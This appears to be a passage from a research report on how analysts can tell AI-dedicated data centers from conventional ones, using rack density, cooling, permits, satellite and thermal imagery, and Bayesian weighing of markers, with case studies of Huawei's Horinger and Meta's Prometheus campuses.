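Prefabricated modules arrive from a factory with much of their equipment already installed. Huawei has 14 modular designs with 1.7 to 7.2 MW of IT power. Two of the largest each have about 7.1 MW in a building of about 1,610 square metres, so they would look almost the same from above. One has 96 liquid-cooled racks at 70 kW, and the other has 48 at 132 kW. Confusing them would double or halve the estimated number of liquid-cooled racks but change their estimated total power by only 6%, so an estimate of computing capacity based on power would be off by much less than one based on rack count.

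Counting containers is riskier because Huawei's IT modules and its outdoor power containers have the same outside dimensions, 12.2 by 3.5 by 4.2 metres. The power containers hold batteries and electrical equipment, and can serve conventional data centers too. An analyst who sees containers of this size beside a building can't assume that they hold computers.

### What a 40 kW average can hide

A 12 MW hall with 300 racks averages 40 kW per rack, and several layouts could produce that average. All 300 could be air-cooled accelerator racks at 40 kW, each with four H100 servers. Or 80 racks could draw 130 kW each and the other 220 about 7 kW each. The hall could also have the same proportions as Huawei's AI hall, with about 218 liquid-cooled racks at 50 kW and 82 network racks at 12 kW.

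If the liquid-cooled racks hold accelerators, the hall is AI-dedicated in all three cases, but its computing capacity differs. The air-cooled racks would hold 9,600 H100s. The 130 kW racks would hold 5,760 Blackwell GPUs if each rack had 72. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. At that rate, the mixed hall would have 14,400 H100-equivalents, 50% more than the air-cooled hall.

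If the analyst can guess the power of each kind of rack, the average gives the accelerator racks' share of IT power:

AI share = p × (a − q) ÷ (a × (p − q))

Here a is the hall's average rack power, p is the power of an accelerator rack and q is the power of every other rack. If the average is 40 kW and accelerator racks draw 130 kW each, they account for 91% of the hall's rack power when the other racks draw 5 kW each and 71% when they draw 15 kW. The accelerator share falls below half only if the other racks draw more than about 24 kW each, which is unusual in conventional halls.

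An analyst can conclude much less from a lower average. At 20 kW, the same two assumptions about the other racks give 78% and 28%, so the hall could be above or below the threshold.

Engineering records can distinguish the three layouts. The figures below assume 15 rows of 20 racks, a 415 V supply, and water that flows at 2 metres a second and warms by 10 K. In the liquid-cooled racks, liquid carries 70% to 90% of the heat.

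| Record | 300 racks at 40 kW, air cooled | 80 at 130 kW, 220 at 7 kW | 218 at 50 kW, 82 at 12 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU capacity without spares | None | 7.3–9.4 MW | 7.6–9.8 MW |
| Air cooling in the hall | 12 MW | 2.6–4.7 MW | 2.1–4.3 MW |
| Water pipe to each row | None, or 11 cm for rear doors | 17–19 cm to four rows | 9–10 cm to every row |
| Current to each row | 1,110 A | 3,600 A to four rows, 200 A to eleven | About 1,100 A |
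| Current to each rack | 56 A | 181 A or 10 A | 70 A or 17 A |

An analyst can use CDU capacity to distinguish the air-cooled hall from the other two, but not to distinguish those two from each other. The row feeds would show that difference if the designer groups the dense racks together, because four rows of 130 kW racks would each need the equivalent of three 1,200 A busways. If every row had five or six dense racks instead, each row would draw about 1,100 A in all three layouts, and the analyst would need to look at the feeds to individual racks.

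The AI share of a site's power is best stated as a range. The low end includes only racks that almost certainly hold accelerators, and the high end adds everything else that might hold accelerators or serve them. In the hall with 80 racks at 130 kW, those racks account for 87% of the power. The other 220 might store data for the accelerators or run unrelated websites, so the AI share is 87% to 100%. An analyst who knew only the average and assumed 130 kW accelerator racks would have to give a range of 71% to 100%.

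If a hall is designed so that the share of heat carried by liquid can vary, dividing its CDU capacity by the lowest share can overstate the power of its liquid-cooled racks. Each AI hall in Huawei's 15.2 MW building has 12 CDUs of 360 kW, four of them spares. The eight working units can remove 2.88 MW, which is 90% of the power of the hall's 50 kW racks. The design assumes that liquid carries 70% of the heat but allows for up to 90%, which would explain the extra capacity. Dividing 2.88 MW by 0.7 gives 4.1 MW of liquid-cooled racks, or 118% of the hall's IT power. Dividing by 0.9 gives the correct 3.2 MW, or 92%.

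The range of possible AI shares can stay wide even with a full rack schedule. Another Huawei design has 1,920 liquid-cooled racks at 21 kW and 828 air-cooled racks at 12 kW. The liquid-cooled racks account for 80% of its 50 MW, but none comes near a density threshold for AI. The design appears in a manual for AI data centers, but Huawei labels its halls "liquid cooling" and "air cooling" rather than "AI" and "common", as in other designs. Without knowing which servers the owner bought, an analyst can't rule out either an AI share of zero or a share of 80% or more.

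### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI had to separate AI buildings from conventional ones without a rack schedule at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in all three of the campus's zones (West, South and North) in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 6, 2026). The zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings but very different cooling equipment.

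In a satellite image from August 2026, two buildings in the South zone have many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone's buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded those buildings.

This is a better comparison than most, because buildings of the same size and height should differ in cooling mainly if they differ in power. Even so, among the buildings that Epoch AI counts as AI, its timeline adds 83 MW of IT power for Building 5 and 42 to 46 MW for each of the other three. The North zone's roof has no visible cooling at all, which is a good reason to exclude it. A twofold difference in cooling would have been a poor reason, because the AI buildings themselves differ by about that much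 in power.

The North zone might also be unfinished. Cottier and Bye note that its cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, but Building 4 in the South zone still lacked several cooling towers in February 2025, and Epoch AI first records their installation in March 2026. The North zone's towers could similarly be installed later.

Dense cooling in the West and South zones shows that they use high power, but doesn't establish that they run AI. For evidence of AI use, Cottier and Bye rely on Huawei documents, which indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers designed mainly to train and run large models. They also expect the campus to serve a variety of users and applications, so some of the power may go to ordinary servers.

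Epoch AI's cooling model gives 286 MW of IT capacity for the four buildings. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, to get about 216 MW. Three of the buildings, with 170 MW, were already operating. Cottier and Bye assume Huawei's Ascend chips fill the occupied racks and estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

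That calculation assigns no power to ordinary racks. Huawei's reference designs for AI buildings with common halls give those halls 5% to 8% of the IT power. The same share at Horinger would lower the estimate by at most about 6,500 H100-equivalents, far less than the uncertainty Epoch AI reports. The occupancy rate could matter more, since Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than neighbouring ones.

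Outside sources confirm the buildings better than their contents. A local government announced in September 2026 that Building 2 had passed completion acceptance filing. Baxtel's directory entry, *Huawei*, lists the campus as operational and built in 2025. Neither completion nor operating status shows which chips are inside.

One of Epoch AI's images shows what looks like vapor above a cooling tower. Others show coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when a fan moves between the moments when the satellite records each colour. These signs are good evidence that the cooling is running, but cooling for ordinary servers would produce them too.

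Chip sales are a check on whether the estimate is possible. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11% of them. Huawei therefore had enough chips to fill the buildings, though it could have sent them elsewhere.

### Meta's Prometheus site

The AI halls at Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, vary in form. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes traditional data center buildings, rows of tents, and halls owned by QTS and Vantage, colocation companies that rent out space. The tents are long structures of waterproof fabric on an aluminium frame, according to Fast Company. Each tent adds about 26 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's timeline, compared with 64 MW for each Vantage building.

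Meta chose tents for speed. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that the first five buildings at New Albany took two to three years each, and that the tents have helped cut construction time in half.

Epoch AI used infrared drone video to work out which tents were running. On August 31, 2026, the roof vents on four of the six southern tents were bright and those on the other two were not. The video also suggested that gas turbines with 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity were operating, close to the 67% of tents that looked warm. The two observations support each other, but they come from one video and are evidence of heat and power rather than of chips.

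Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 471 MW with four tents running. It expected eight more tents to raise this to 676 MW by the end of November, once their gas plants were ready. It projects 1,022 MW for 2028. An analyst who counted every finished tent as operational in August would have included 14 that had no power yet.

Averaging across a mixed campus can also hide differences in backup power. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the tents have prefabricated power and cooling modules but no backup diesel generators. If the other buildings have full backup, the generator ratio for the whole campus could look fairly normal even though the ratio for the tents is zero. The analyst should match generators to buildings before calculating the ratio.

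### How readily conventional buildings convert

Meta has abandoned some conventional buildings because of AI and filled others with accelerators. In late 2022 it cancelled an expansion in Odense, Denmark, and began reworking some of its 11 projects under development, according to DCD's *After Meta cancels Odense data center expansion, other projects are being rescoped*. Meta spokesman Peter Münster said that AI at scale needs "a different type of data center" than the company's regular services do. The new buildings would have liquid cooling.

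Meta also paused work in Temple, Texas, and Huntsville, Alabama. In *Meta's Huntsville, Alabama data center expansion next to be stopped*, DCD expected both projects to resume with the new design. At Temple, Meta had partly built one of its traditional H-shaped data centers by February 2023 and had demolished it by April, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Temple*. The first two replacement buildings opened in December 2025, with a combined 152 MW of IT power.

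Working data centers can be converted for AI within months, even though tearing down a half-built one suggests that conversion is difficult. Meta soon needed more GPUs than its AI buildings could hold, so it emptied five working data centers and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in what it calls "a matter of months". At 10 kW for each server of eight GPUs, the cluster would draw about 161 MW, or 32 MW per building, which fits Meta's description of a building's power as typically in the low tens of megawatts. H100 servers can use air cooling, so Meta could install them without bringing water to the racks.

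Blackwell racks were harder to accommodate because Meta's traditional buildings have no facility liquid cooling. Meta solved this with a group of six racks. Two together hold 72 GPUs that draw about 140 kW, and the other four are liquid-to-air cooling units. The group averages 23 kW per rack position, below the 30 kW threshold for hall averages.

These decisions are consistent given Meta's alternatives in each case. Meta could redesign an unfinished building before committing to years of inefficient use, but a finished building with a grid connection was the fastest place to put GPUs. DCD expected Meta to complete nearly finished buildings to the old design. The old design is therefore weak evidence that a Meta building isn't used for AI, and a floor plan from 2020 may not match what the building holds in 2026.

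Huawei and Meinhardt recommend new construction for AI, and converting existing halls only when that is not feasible. Most existing halls are air-cooled, and many lack the power, ceiling height or floor strength for dense racks. For example, a 300 kW rack with a full duplicate supply would need at least 18 three-phase feeds of 63 A, while data centers now commonly use 32 A feeds. Huawei sells equipment for new halls, so it has an interest in this advice, but Meta, a buyer, reached a similar conclusion at Temple.

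Conversions are common in China too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers there and describes the fleet as "built retail-first and flipped by AI". Retail data centers rent space to many small customers, so their original plans would probably show ordinary racks.

A conversion leaves traces in later permits and purchase records. Huawei and Meinhardt recommend adding branches to the chilled-water pipes, using heat exchangers to keep dirty cooling-tower water out of the new loop, and placing prefabricated power containers outdoors. If the floor is too weak, the owner can reinforce it or leave gaps between the racks. Gaps lower the power per square metre, so a converted hall may look less dense than a new one with identical racks.

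### What "AI-ready" means

If a permit or brochure calls a hall "AI-ready", the owner could install accelerators there but may not have bought any or even chosen which ones to buy.

The construction schedule explains why. In one approach that Huawei and Meinhardt recommend, the owner spends about 14 months on the building and its main power and cooling systems, knowing only roughly how much power the racks will draw and how much of their heat will go to liquid. The equipment that depends on the chips, including the low-voltage power distribution, the racks' liquid loop and the racks themselves, comes in about the last three months. An owner who applies for a building permit at the start may be more than a year from choosing the hardware, and could still rent the hall to a customer with ordinary servers.

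Official wording can also leave AI out. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Project Pasca* (2022), a filing that appears to be for Meta's Temple site, lists a 701,631-square-foot project with an estimated cost of $880 million. It gives the scope of work as "Data Center", so a search of filings for "AI" would miss it.

The AI share of a convertible hall should be a range from zero to the most that the installed equipment could support. Suppose a hall with 12 MW of IT power has 4 MW of CDUs, not counting spares, and the owner expects liquid to carry 80% of the heat from each accelerator rack. The hall could support 5 MW of liquid-cooled accelerator racks, or 42% of its IT power. The upper limit would be higher if the air handlers could also cool racks of H100 or B300 servers.

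Records from the final months can raise the lower limit. If the owner takes delivery of 30 accelerator racks at 130 kW each, at least 3.9 MW of the hall's capacity is for AI, and the range becomes 33% to 42%. An order alone is weaker evidence, because an owner with several halls could send the racks to any of them.

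## Combining the markers and testing the result

Few of the records described so far can show on their own whether a building is an AI data center, so an analyst has to choose which to check first and decide how much each finding should change the judgment. It makes sense to start with the records that are quickest to check, because a few hours of reading can rule out many buildings, while an inspection takes much longer and needs legal access.

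### An order of work

| Step | Evidence | Cost or access | Findings that should stop or reverse the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner, tenants, company filings, published hardware | Hours of reading | A supercomputer without accelerators, or a working crypto mine |
| 2 | Permits and published plans | Hours to days | Too little power to matter, or a rack schedule with mostly ordinary racks |
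| 3 | Ordinary satellite images | Free to several thousand dollars each | A warehouse, or an unfinished building |
| 4 | Thermal images | Bought from specialists | Cold cooling equipment at a site that is supposed to be running |
| 5 | Unpublished drawings, purchase and customs records | Help from a supplier or government | Servers with ordinary processors or mining chips |
| 6 | Inspection | Entry to the hall | Whatever chips the inspector finds |

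The first step would have ruled out ARCHER2, because its host published the hardware. If a filing instead names accelerators at the site, the analyst can conclude that it is an AI data center and move on to estimating how many accelerators there are. Finding no record of the hardware is no reason to stop, but the analyst needs a third category for sites that remain unresolved. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers and classed those without site-specific evidence of AI as unresolved, not as conventional.

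Announcements and permits can be wrong, so images are worth buying even for a well-documented site. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that even the foundations were unfinished in an image from April 3. At the first Colossus site, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15. If an image contradicts a document about what is on the site, the analyst should trust the image.

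Sources disagree about whether to use satellite images earlier, to search for unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend them as a first filter for facilities of 10 MW or more. The Federation doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers this way unless they already know where to look, because many of the buildings are too generic. Reading permits first could also save money. At $1,000 an image, pictures of 1,000 candidates would cost $1 million, and permits might cut both the list and the cost to a tenth. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar order. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan its inspections.

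Outsiders usually have to stop at step 5. Governments can search customs records for key components, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking data center suppliers for their private documents. An inspection provides stronger evidence than any of the earlier steps, but only for the halls the inspector enters.

### How much one marker should change the judgment

Bayes' rule determines how much a marker changes the probability that a hall is AI-dedicated. The imaginary marker used earlier to explain base rates appears in 90% of AI halls and 10% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 candidate halls (20%) are AI-dedicated, the marker appears in 180 of them and in 80 of the other 800. A hall with the marker therefore has a 69% probability (180 ÷ 260) of being an AI hall.

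The rule is easier to apply repeatedly in terms of odds, the number of AI halls for each hall of another kind:

new odds = old odds × (share of AI halls with the marker ÷ share of other halls with the marker)

The old odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The marker is nine times as common in AI halls, so the new odds are 2.25, which is again a probability of 69%. If the analyst then finds a second marker with the same error rates, and the two are independent, the odds rise ninefold again to 20.25, a probability of 95%. Of the 1,000 halls, 162 AI halls and 8 others would have both markers.

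Independence requires that conventional halls with the first marker be no more likely than other conventional halls to have the second. The same must hold among AI halls.

### Why density, cooling and busways overlap

The main markers aren't independent evidence of an AI data center, because dense racks need both liquid cooling and heavy busways whatever their chips compute. Water use isn't independent evidence either. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), the heat from dense racks determines the cooling method, which affects how much water a site uses.

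If the first marker was a rack density above 50 kW, perhaps 40 of the 80 conventional halls that had it are ordinary halls whose plans the analyst misread, for example by counting spare capacity. The other 40 really are dense because they hold supercomputers or crypto mines. A check for liquid cooling would rule out the 40 misread halls but not the 40 dense ones. If 162 AI halls also have both markers, the probability that a hall with both is an AI hall is 162 ÷ 202, or 80%, well short of 95%.

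Next, the analyst finds heavy busways. All 202 remaining halls have them, so the probability stays at 80%. Treating the three markers as independent would have given 99.5%.

The second marker was still worth checking because it caught mistakes in reading the plans. But once the analyst is sure that a hall is dense, more evidence of density can't raise the probability that it is used for AI above AI's share of dense halls.

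A building can produce several of these markers without any AI. Data Centre Solutions' *Hut 8 energises Vega Data Center* describes a crypto mine with direct-to-chip liquid cooling and up to 180 kW per rack. The mine would pass a 100 kW density threshold and a check for cold plates, and its racks must have heavy power feeds.

The share of AI sites before testing matters as much as the overlap. Xie and colleagues expect 391 of their 9,946 data centers, or 4%, to be AI-oriented by 2030, with 29% of the capacity. Among 451 sites they had already picked out as possibly relevant to AI, they confirmed 181, or 40%, as AI sites, and some of the rest may be too. The table applies the invented error rates to the 4% and 40% shares.

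| AI share of candidates | After one marker | After two independent markers | After two overlapping markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, all data centers | 27% | 77% | 40% |
| 20%, the example | 69% | 95% | 80% |
| 40%, preselected sites | 86% | 98% | 92% |

In a search of all data centers, a hall with both high rack power density and liquid cooling would still be more likely to be conventional than AI-dedicated at these error rates. An analyst who starts from a good list of candidates can use the same evidence to be fairly confident that a hall is AI-dedicated.

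### Evidence with a different cause

To overcome the limit set by dense conventional halls, the analyst needs evidence that depends on what the chips do. Delivery records that name accelerators are the best example short of an inspection. Suppose the analyst can find such records for half of AI halls, and for 1% of other halls because a shipment went to a different building. Finding one would raise the probability from the example's 80% to 99.5%. Finding none would lower it only to 67%, because half of AI halls have no such record either.

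Network equipment helps rule out only one kind of false positive. Thousands of fast switch ports would rule out a bitcoin mine such as Hut 8's, but not a scientific supercomputer, which also has a fast network.

Company filings can be independent of the building's design, since they may describe chips, customers or contracts. Chip supply data can also be independent of the design. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI combines this data with permits and its cooling model, but still labels its identification of the site's user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

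A press release, the news stories based on it and a directory entry are one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same company announcement. Commercial labels can also duplicate other evidence. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's effects on the power grid, identifies AI data centers with a label from the data company Aterio. If a supplier bases its label on power and cooling, an analyst who combines the label with those markers counts the same evidence twice.

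### Tests of finding data centers from above

Researchers have tested satellite detection more directly than any of the markers for AI. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

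Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample. A perfect score on 10 sites would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 sites, the limit would be 3%. The result also depends on the mix of sites. Amazon's 50 MW building in Manassas has no obvious cooling equipment outside, so in a sample with many buildings like it, the method might have missed sites well above 10 MW.

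They also give no false positive rate, which determines whether the program could search a whole country. They cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If the program checked a million other buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, more than seven for every real site.

The cutoff near 10 MW fits what Koopmanschap and Barten found about cooling equipment, which becomes more ordinary as a facility shrinks.

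| Facility size | Power | Cooling visible outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling tower arrays or large chiller plants | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

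Sharper aerial photographs don't solve this, since they show the same ordinary equipment in more detail. Electricity records also become less useful as the load gets smaller. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, although smelters, paper mills and chip factories have such loads too. A steady 100 kW load could belong to any of millions of US businesses.

Combining overhead images with utility records still helps, because the two fail for different reasons. A data center that looks like an ordinary office from above may draw far more power than an office would, and one with its own generators may have unremarkable utility bills but cooling equipment that is easy to see from above.

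Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on Clymer's work alone, and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Because the limit is measured in power, a site of that size can hold more computing capacity as chips improve. If each GB200 rack and its supporting equipment draws 150 kW, a 10 MW site could hold about 4,800 GPUs, or roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents. These figures don't include the added uncertainty from deliberate concealment, which Koopmanschap and Barten conclude could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

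### What thermal images add

Thermal satellite images can show whether a finished building is running, as the infrared drone video did at Prometheus. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu says it makes clear which parts of the mine were active.

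Each pixel is 3.5 metres across. A 12-metre chiller would span between three and four pixels, so an analyst could tell which rows of equipment were warm but couldn't count the fans. The image was already old when it was published. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that SatVu's first satellite took it before the camera failed. The replacement satellite went into orbit on March 30, 2026, and SatVu released images from it on May 7, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*.

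The Rockdale image also shows that heat alone can't distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center. SatVu didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to Riot Platforms' 700 MW facility. A hall of AI accelerators drawing the same power would give off just as much heat.

Thermal images are most useful when the analyst already knows what a building is for. Epoch AI has followed the conversion of Helios, a former crypto mine, into an AI data center with a projected 528 MW of IT power. In April 2026 the first building looked substantially complete, but ordinary images showed no clear sign that it was operating. Heat from that building's cooling equipment could have confirmed that it was running, but heat from elsewhere on the site might have come from leftover mining machines.

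SatVu tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can often detect the start of operations days or weeks before an announcement, but it doesn't say how often it is right.

A series of images could reveal a little more than one. Scher and Thiergart expect a working data center to stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. A mine that shuts down when electricity is expensive would show larger swings. Power meter readings might eventually reveal more about what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a way to recognize training from a site's power draw, but tests it only on simulated data.

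### Testing whether a data center is for AI

Clymer's results and the size limits both concern whether a building is a data center. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Xie and colleagues came closest to testing whether the two can be told apart, but they used published facts about each site instead of images.

Xie and colleagues collected 2,280 public records on the 451 possible AI sites, and counted a site as confirmed only if the records showed AI-specific or AI-optimized equipment there. They then trained a model to recognize sites like the 181 they had confirmed. The model is a set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include power capacity, rack density, cooling design, liquid cooling, PUE and facility size. They then extracted simple threshold rules from the model that combine different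 kinds of marker.

They tested the rules on companies that the model hadn't seen in training. This is an important precaution, because a model could otherwise do well just by learning what one company's standard building looks like. The score for each rule is its enrichment:

enrichment = confirmed AI share of the sites that the rule selects ÷ confirmed AI share of all sites in the test

In the invented example, the first marker raised the AI share from 20% to 69%, an enrichment of about 3.5. A rule that picked sites at random would score 1. Xie and colleagues define enrichment in their main text but don't give the rules' scores there. They describe the model as a screen for likely candidates, not as a way to sort AI sites from the rest.

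The design can't give a false positive rate because that would require sites known to be conventional, and Xie and colleagues have only confirmed and unresolved sites. An unresolved site that a rule selects may be a false positive or an AI data center that nobody has documented.

The test may also overstate how well the markers work. "Purpose-built infrastructure" is among the evidence that can confirm a site, so some sites may count as AI partly because of the same dense racks or liquid cooling that the model uses to predict AI. Companies that advertise AI also have good reason to publish their rack densities, which could make the markers look more reliable than they would be for operators who disclose little.

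Borderline sites receive a weight between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues reclassified each site 5,000 times with random disturbances, and the weight is the share of runs in which the site was classified as AI-oriented. They caution that a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean the site has a 70% chance of being for AI, or that AI uses 70% of its power. Their definition also includes mixed sites, so a correct classification wouldn't establish that any particular hall is dedicated to AI.

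A direct test would have analysts apply the markers to halls whose contents are known to the testers but not to the analysts. If the true false positive rate were 10%, about 140 conventional halls would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points. The sample would have to include supercomputers, crypto mines and water-cooled cloud servers in realistic proportions, because almost any marker would look accurate if tested only on ordinary air-cooled halls.
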